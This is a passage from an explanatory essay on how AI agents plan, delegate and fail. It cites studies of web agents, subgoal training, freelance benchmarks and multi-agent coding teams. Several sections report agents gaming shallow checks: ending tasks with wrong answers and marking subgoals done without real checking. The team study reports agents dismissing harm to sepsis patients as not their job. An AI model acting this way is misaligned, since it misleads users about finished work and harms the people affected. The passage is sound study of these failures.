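| The better of rice and chickpeas, with a perfect forecast | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Rice with irrigation, before its cost | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Sorghum earns 2 less than a perfect forecast would allow. But if nobody can forecast the year, sorghum is the best of the three crops and its value loss is zero, so even a far more intelligent farmer would plant it. Chaos therefore lowers the best result anyone can attain, which can make it easier for an agent with limited computation to come close to it.

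Such a plan requires a rough idea of the possible outcomes and an option that does tolerably well in all of them. Sometimes there is no such option. If a storm is equally likely to hit any one of ten towns and there is only one rescue team, sending the team to one town in advance will be wrong nine times out of ten, so a better forecast would help a great deal.

The farmer can also change the surroundings so that there is less to predict. With irrigation, rice earns 10 every year. Irrigation beats sorghum if it costs less than 3 a year, and beats even a perfect forecast if it costs less than 1. Changing the surroundings suits places that an agent can enclose or control at a reasonable price, such as a field, a warehouse or a factory floor. It works less well in a market or in politics, where other people can resist the change or respond in ways that are hard to predict.

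These replies weaken the claim that unpredictable events make agents ineffective, but they don't answer all of Barak and Edelman's argument. Frequent correction turns one long plan into many short decisions, which people with good AI tools can also make. A company run by AI would then gain less from predicting further ahead than from noticing and fixing its mistakes sooner, provided its agents can keep doing so throughout a long task.

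## Language-model agents on websites and freelance projects

A language-model agent is a program that describes the current situation to a language model, carries out the action the model chooses, reports the result, and repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. People use such agents to shop online, write software and prepare reports. These tasks seldom come with a proof checker or a fixed list of items to obtain, so the agent usually has to decide how to divide the task and when each part is done.

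### What an agent leaves out along the way

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting room in Leeds for 40 people, with step-free access, for under £2,000. The agent writes a plan in words: search for venues, make a shortlist, compare prices, book. The plan leaves out how each venue's website works, because the agent can't know that until it opens the site. The agent then pursues one subgoal at a time. While it compares prices, it has little reason to look at photographs of the entrances.

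According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can take in up to a million tokens at once. If each web page takes 10,000 tokens, that is enough for 100 pages. When the record of a task grows too long, agents commonly replace the older part with a summary. Here the summary might be: "Three rooms are free. The Mill is cheapest at £1,600." The summary is accurate and far shorter than the pages it replaces, but it omits the flight of steps at the Mill's entrance.

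The agent may also delegate parts of the task. Claude Fable 5 can run several subagents in parallel, each with its own record. If the main agent tells a subagent to book the cheapest of the three rooms, the subagent books the Mill. It never saw the request for step-free access, so it has no reason to object. It reports that the booking succeeded. The main agent's summary doesn't mention the steps at the Mill, so the main agent tells the user that the room is ready.

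A summary is a state abstraction because it treats all the histories that would produce it as the same situation. In the Tower of Hanoi, a list of disk positions keeps everything that matters. An agent looking for a room can't be sure its summary does, because it may not know which details matter until later. Copying the user's requirements word for word into every summary and assignment would have prevented this mistake. It would not help with a fact nobody thought to ask about, such as roadworks outside the venue, unless the agent had kept the original pages and knew to reread them.

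### Where web agents fail

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested planning, execution and replanning separately, using 104 tasks on live websites. Most of its figures are for GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, so they are a better guide to where agents fail than to how often the best agents fail now.

The researchers compared the model's plans with plans based on experts' notes about the essential steps. The model wrote some plans in ordinary language and others in PDDL, a formal notation for stating what each action requires and changes.

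| | Human plan | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals per plan | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Actions taken to carry out the plan | 7.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| Human steps with an exact counterpart | – | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps missing from the plan | – | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The model rarely omitted a step. More often it split one step into several or added unnecessary ones. A plan can also include the right step but leave out some of its details. One human plan included a search for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The model's version filtered for cars made "before 2015", meaning 2014 or earlier. This filter includes cars from 1991 and excludes those from 2015, so an agent that follows the plan perfectly will still get the wrong list.

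To test execution alone, Aghzal and colleagues gave the agent the human plans. It completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. The plans had about three subgoals each, so an agent that achieved each subgoal 73% of the time would complete roughly 38.5% of them. With the human plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

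So good subgoals were not enough. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not work. In one task, it had to filter job listings for the safety department but clicked a "Safety" button that opened a page about the company's safety practices. In another, it had to find deals for Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park. Its plan was to open the deals section, select the park and read the deals, but the agent failed three times to select the park from a menu. The human plan avoided the menu by going to the park's own page. The model's plan looked reasonable but, like a coarse plan that ignores a locked door, it depended on a step the agent could not carry out.

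In that case, a second call to the model, used to check each subgoal, correctly flagged that the agent had not selected the park. Agents also treat steps as finished when they aren't. One typed a ZIP code into a search box and moved on without checking the results. If the site had rejected the code or shown stores in another town, every later step would have relied on a false assumption. The automatic checker is only a partial remedy, since the researchers agreed with just 41 of the 50 verdicts they reviewed. At that rate, if its errors are independent, all three verdicts on a three-step plan would be right only 55% of the time.

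Letting the agent write one new plan after a failure raised both the success rate and the share of subgoals achieved, even though the new plans were less like the human ones. The new PDDL plans left out 14.5% of the human steps, up from 2.2%. Some of that increase may be an artifact, because the model was instructed to omit completed steps if it was continuing its old plan. Results may have improved because the first plan was partly a guess about the website, while the second drew on what the agent had seen there.

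### When a written plan makes things worse

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, tested whether ready-made plans help. GPT-4o wrote plans for five other models to follow in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. On familiar kinds of tasks, the plans lowered all five models' success rates. Qwen2.5-7B's, for example, fell from 72% to 56%. But in a simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4o's plans raised all five models' scores on familiar kinds of tasks.

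Tan and colleagues then trained a planner to choose how much detail each task needs, from one to three levels. Using this planner's plans, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded at 85% of the familiar household tasks. But an earlier method that trained a planner to write plans with a single level of detail had already reached 83%, so for this model most of the improvement came from training the planner rather than from adapting the detail. The training also took a lot of computation, because for each training task the researchers generated 15 candidate plans and had an agent try each one several times to find the shortest of the plans that worked best.

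### Learning to choose subgoals and keep them

In *HiPER* (2026), Peng, Liu and colleagues trained agents to set their own subgoals. At every turn, the model writes three things: whether to keep or replace its current subgoal, the subgoal itself, and the next action. The agent receives a reward only for completing the whole task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training procedure has to work out which of many separate actions deserve credit for that reward. HiPER also treats each stretch of play under one subgoal as a single long step and calculates

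δ = R + γⁿ × V(end) − V(start),

where R is the reward earned during those n turns and V is the estimated value of choosing a new subgoal at that point. If V rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over five turns, R is zero and γ = 0.99, then δ is about 0.27, so training makes the model more likely to choose that subgoal in similar situations. A separate calculation gives credit to the individual actions within the stretch.

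With Qwen2.5-7B, HiPER succeeded at 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.8% for the best earlier method. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it reached 83.3%, compared with 75.2%.

Peng and colleagues also tried the parts separately in ALFWorld, using a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | No explicit subgoals | Explicit subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
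| PPO, a standard method | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO, which compares groups of attempts | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO, the best earlier method | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

Without training, asking the model for subgoals made it perform worse, possibly because it had trouble with the required format. With PPO, explicit subgoals added 13 points, and HiPER's way of assigning credit added another 14. But GiGPO did well without explicit subgoals, and they didn't improve GRPO's results. Removing the hierarchy therefore lowers performance a lot with some training methods and little or not at all with others.

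HiPER decides whether to switch subgoals by comparing the value of choosing a new one with the value of continuing the old one. A similar comparison made the option-critic's options shrink to single steps, but HiPER's favors switching less because it uses the average value of the subgoals the model would write, which can be lower than the value of continuing. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that their agents learned to keep subgoals for several turns.

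Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, got a different result with a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. By the end of HiPER training, on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, the agent replaced a subgoal it had held for only one turn. The subgoals did little more than describe the next action. The researchers added a small penalty for replacing a subgoal too soon and another for keeping it too long. The agent then held each subgoal for an average of about four turns in ALFWorld and three in WebShop. Its success rate rose from 83% to 91% in ALFWorld and from 61% to 69% in WebShop. These averages come from only three training runs each, but a second small model improved even more in ALFWorld, from 29% to 52%.

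### Rewards for progress on a website

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply the subgoals. They first checked the quality of these subgoals. When an agent completed every subgoal, it succeeded at the task 79% of the time. But 40% of the successful attempts had not completed every subgoal, often because the agent had found another way. The lists were more useful as a measure of progress than as a pass-or-fail test. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had completed the larger share of its subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

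Their training method, MiRA, therefore uses subgoals to estimate progress without requiring the agent to complete them. A neural network learns to predict P, the agent's progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and each action earns a bonus of

α × [P(after) − P(before)],

where α sets the size of the bonus. If progress goes from 0.25 to 0.5, back to 0.25 and up to 0.5 again, the three bonuses add up to 0.25α, the same as for going straight there. An agent can't collect more by completing and undoing the same subgoal. It can, however, collect part of the bonus for an attempt that ends with the wrong answer.

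Wang and colleagues used MiRA to train Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on copies of shopping, mapping, forum and software-development sites. The model completed 43.0% of 165 test tasks, compared with about 35% when it was trained without the progress bonus. The subgoals shaped the agent's training, as the milestone rewards did in Minecraft, but the agent needed no separate planner when it acted.

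The kind of failure also changed. After imitation training alone, Gemma got stuck partway in about 33% of attempts, often repeating the same actions. With MiRA this fell to about 21%, but in about 31% of attempts the agent now stopped with a wrong result. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to training that rewards successful endings, which encourages the agent to end a task even when it is unsure, and partly to the automatic judge, which often checks that the agent has reached the right page but not the details of its answer.

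Agents can apply an equally shallow test to their own subgoals. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist to review at every step, which raised its success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%. In an example they present as a success, the user asks the agent to review a to-do list on a software site and open the first item. The agent marks "review the list" as done because the items are on the screen and it has listed them in its notes. If the user wanted to know which items were urgent, the agent has passed its own test without finding that out.

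### Freelance projects and the professional's standard

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often judges find the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met this standard in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

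Progress on this scale is strong evidence that agents can handle long and varied work, but weaker evidence that they come close to the best possible result, because the index only counts how often an agent reaches a threshold. Suppose we grade each project from 0 to 100, and the professional always scores 70. An agent that also always scores 70 would get 100% on the index. An agent that scores 100 on half the projects and 60 on the rest would get 50%, even though its average value loss (the shortfall from 100) is 20 points and the first agent's is 30.

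In Simon's terms, the professional's work serves as an aspiration level. It is a demanding one, since a client paid for work of this standard, but a professional with a deadline and a fixed fee is probably satisficing too. A typical professional wouldn't score 100%. If two equally skilled freelancers did the same projects and rarely tied, each would match or beat the other about half the time, so 41.3% is closer to parity than it looks. But a freelancer's weaker work is usually still usable, and the percentage doesn't distinguish agent failures that are slightly worse than the professional's work from those that are worthless.

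A closer test of maximizing would have ten professionals do each project and compare the agent's work with the best of the ten. An agent exactly as skilled as the professionals would win only one time in eleven. Price would also matter, because a client may prefer adequate work for $5 to excellent work for $500.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, defines an agent's time horizon as how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at just under an hour and found that the longest horizon of any agent had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the longest horizon would have reached six or seven hours by November 2026. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is no sign that progress has slowed.

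The horizon depends heavily on how much reliability the user needs. For a success rate of 80%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only about 15 minutes. If we round its 50% horizon up to an hour, a simple curve fits both figures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. On this curve, 95% reliability would limit the agent to tasks of about three minutes. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and the measure counts successes, so it has the same limitation as the freelance index: a program that passes its tests may be far from the best one for the job.

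### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also lose track of a task's purpose when it is delegated to several of them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided a programming task among eight coders. Each team ran on a single Claude model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five models.

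One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of them and no one else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Within the budget, it could treat only 14, or half the cases. The best program therefore depends on how one weighs money against lives, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard.

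Teams chose differently from single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less with the other two models. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, two goals that they also could not fully achieve together. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points. The other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a small gap on one task does not mean that a model will have a small gap on another.

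To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Some agents argued that the problem needed no fixing or was someone else's job. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people who would act alone may fail to act in a group. A coder's module can meet its assignment while the assembled program causes sick patients to be sent home. Similarly, Simon saw the playground officials in Milwaukee judge the budget by their own department's subgoals.

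Averaged over the five models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team's. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. This suggests those behaviors explain most of the gap, although the researchers did not assign them at random. In the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of it.

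The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points. For sepsis, it measures the share of cases caught, and for news, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation:

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26.4 | 1.5 |
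| A written safety specification for everyone | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both the responsible coder and the specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the specification with a responsible coder, or safety lead, was the most reliable remedy, though it did not close the gap in the news task. The two parts seem to work differently. The safety lead made the team more likely to test the whole program and fix the problems it found. The specification had little effect on testing but probably made each coder more cautious. On a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals, a similar combination worked best with Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap there.

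Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably help either. Unlike the other coders, the safety lead was assigned to check the whole program and allowed to change any file, including other coders' work. Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents usually have good reason to stay within their assignments, since an agent that goes beyond its instructions can also cause harm.
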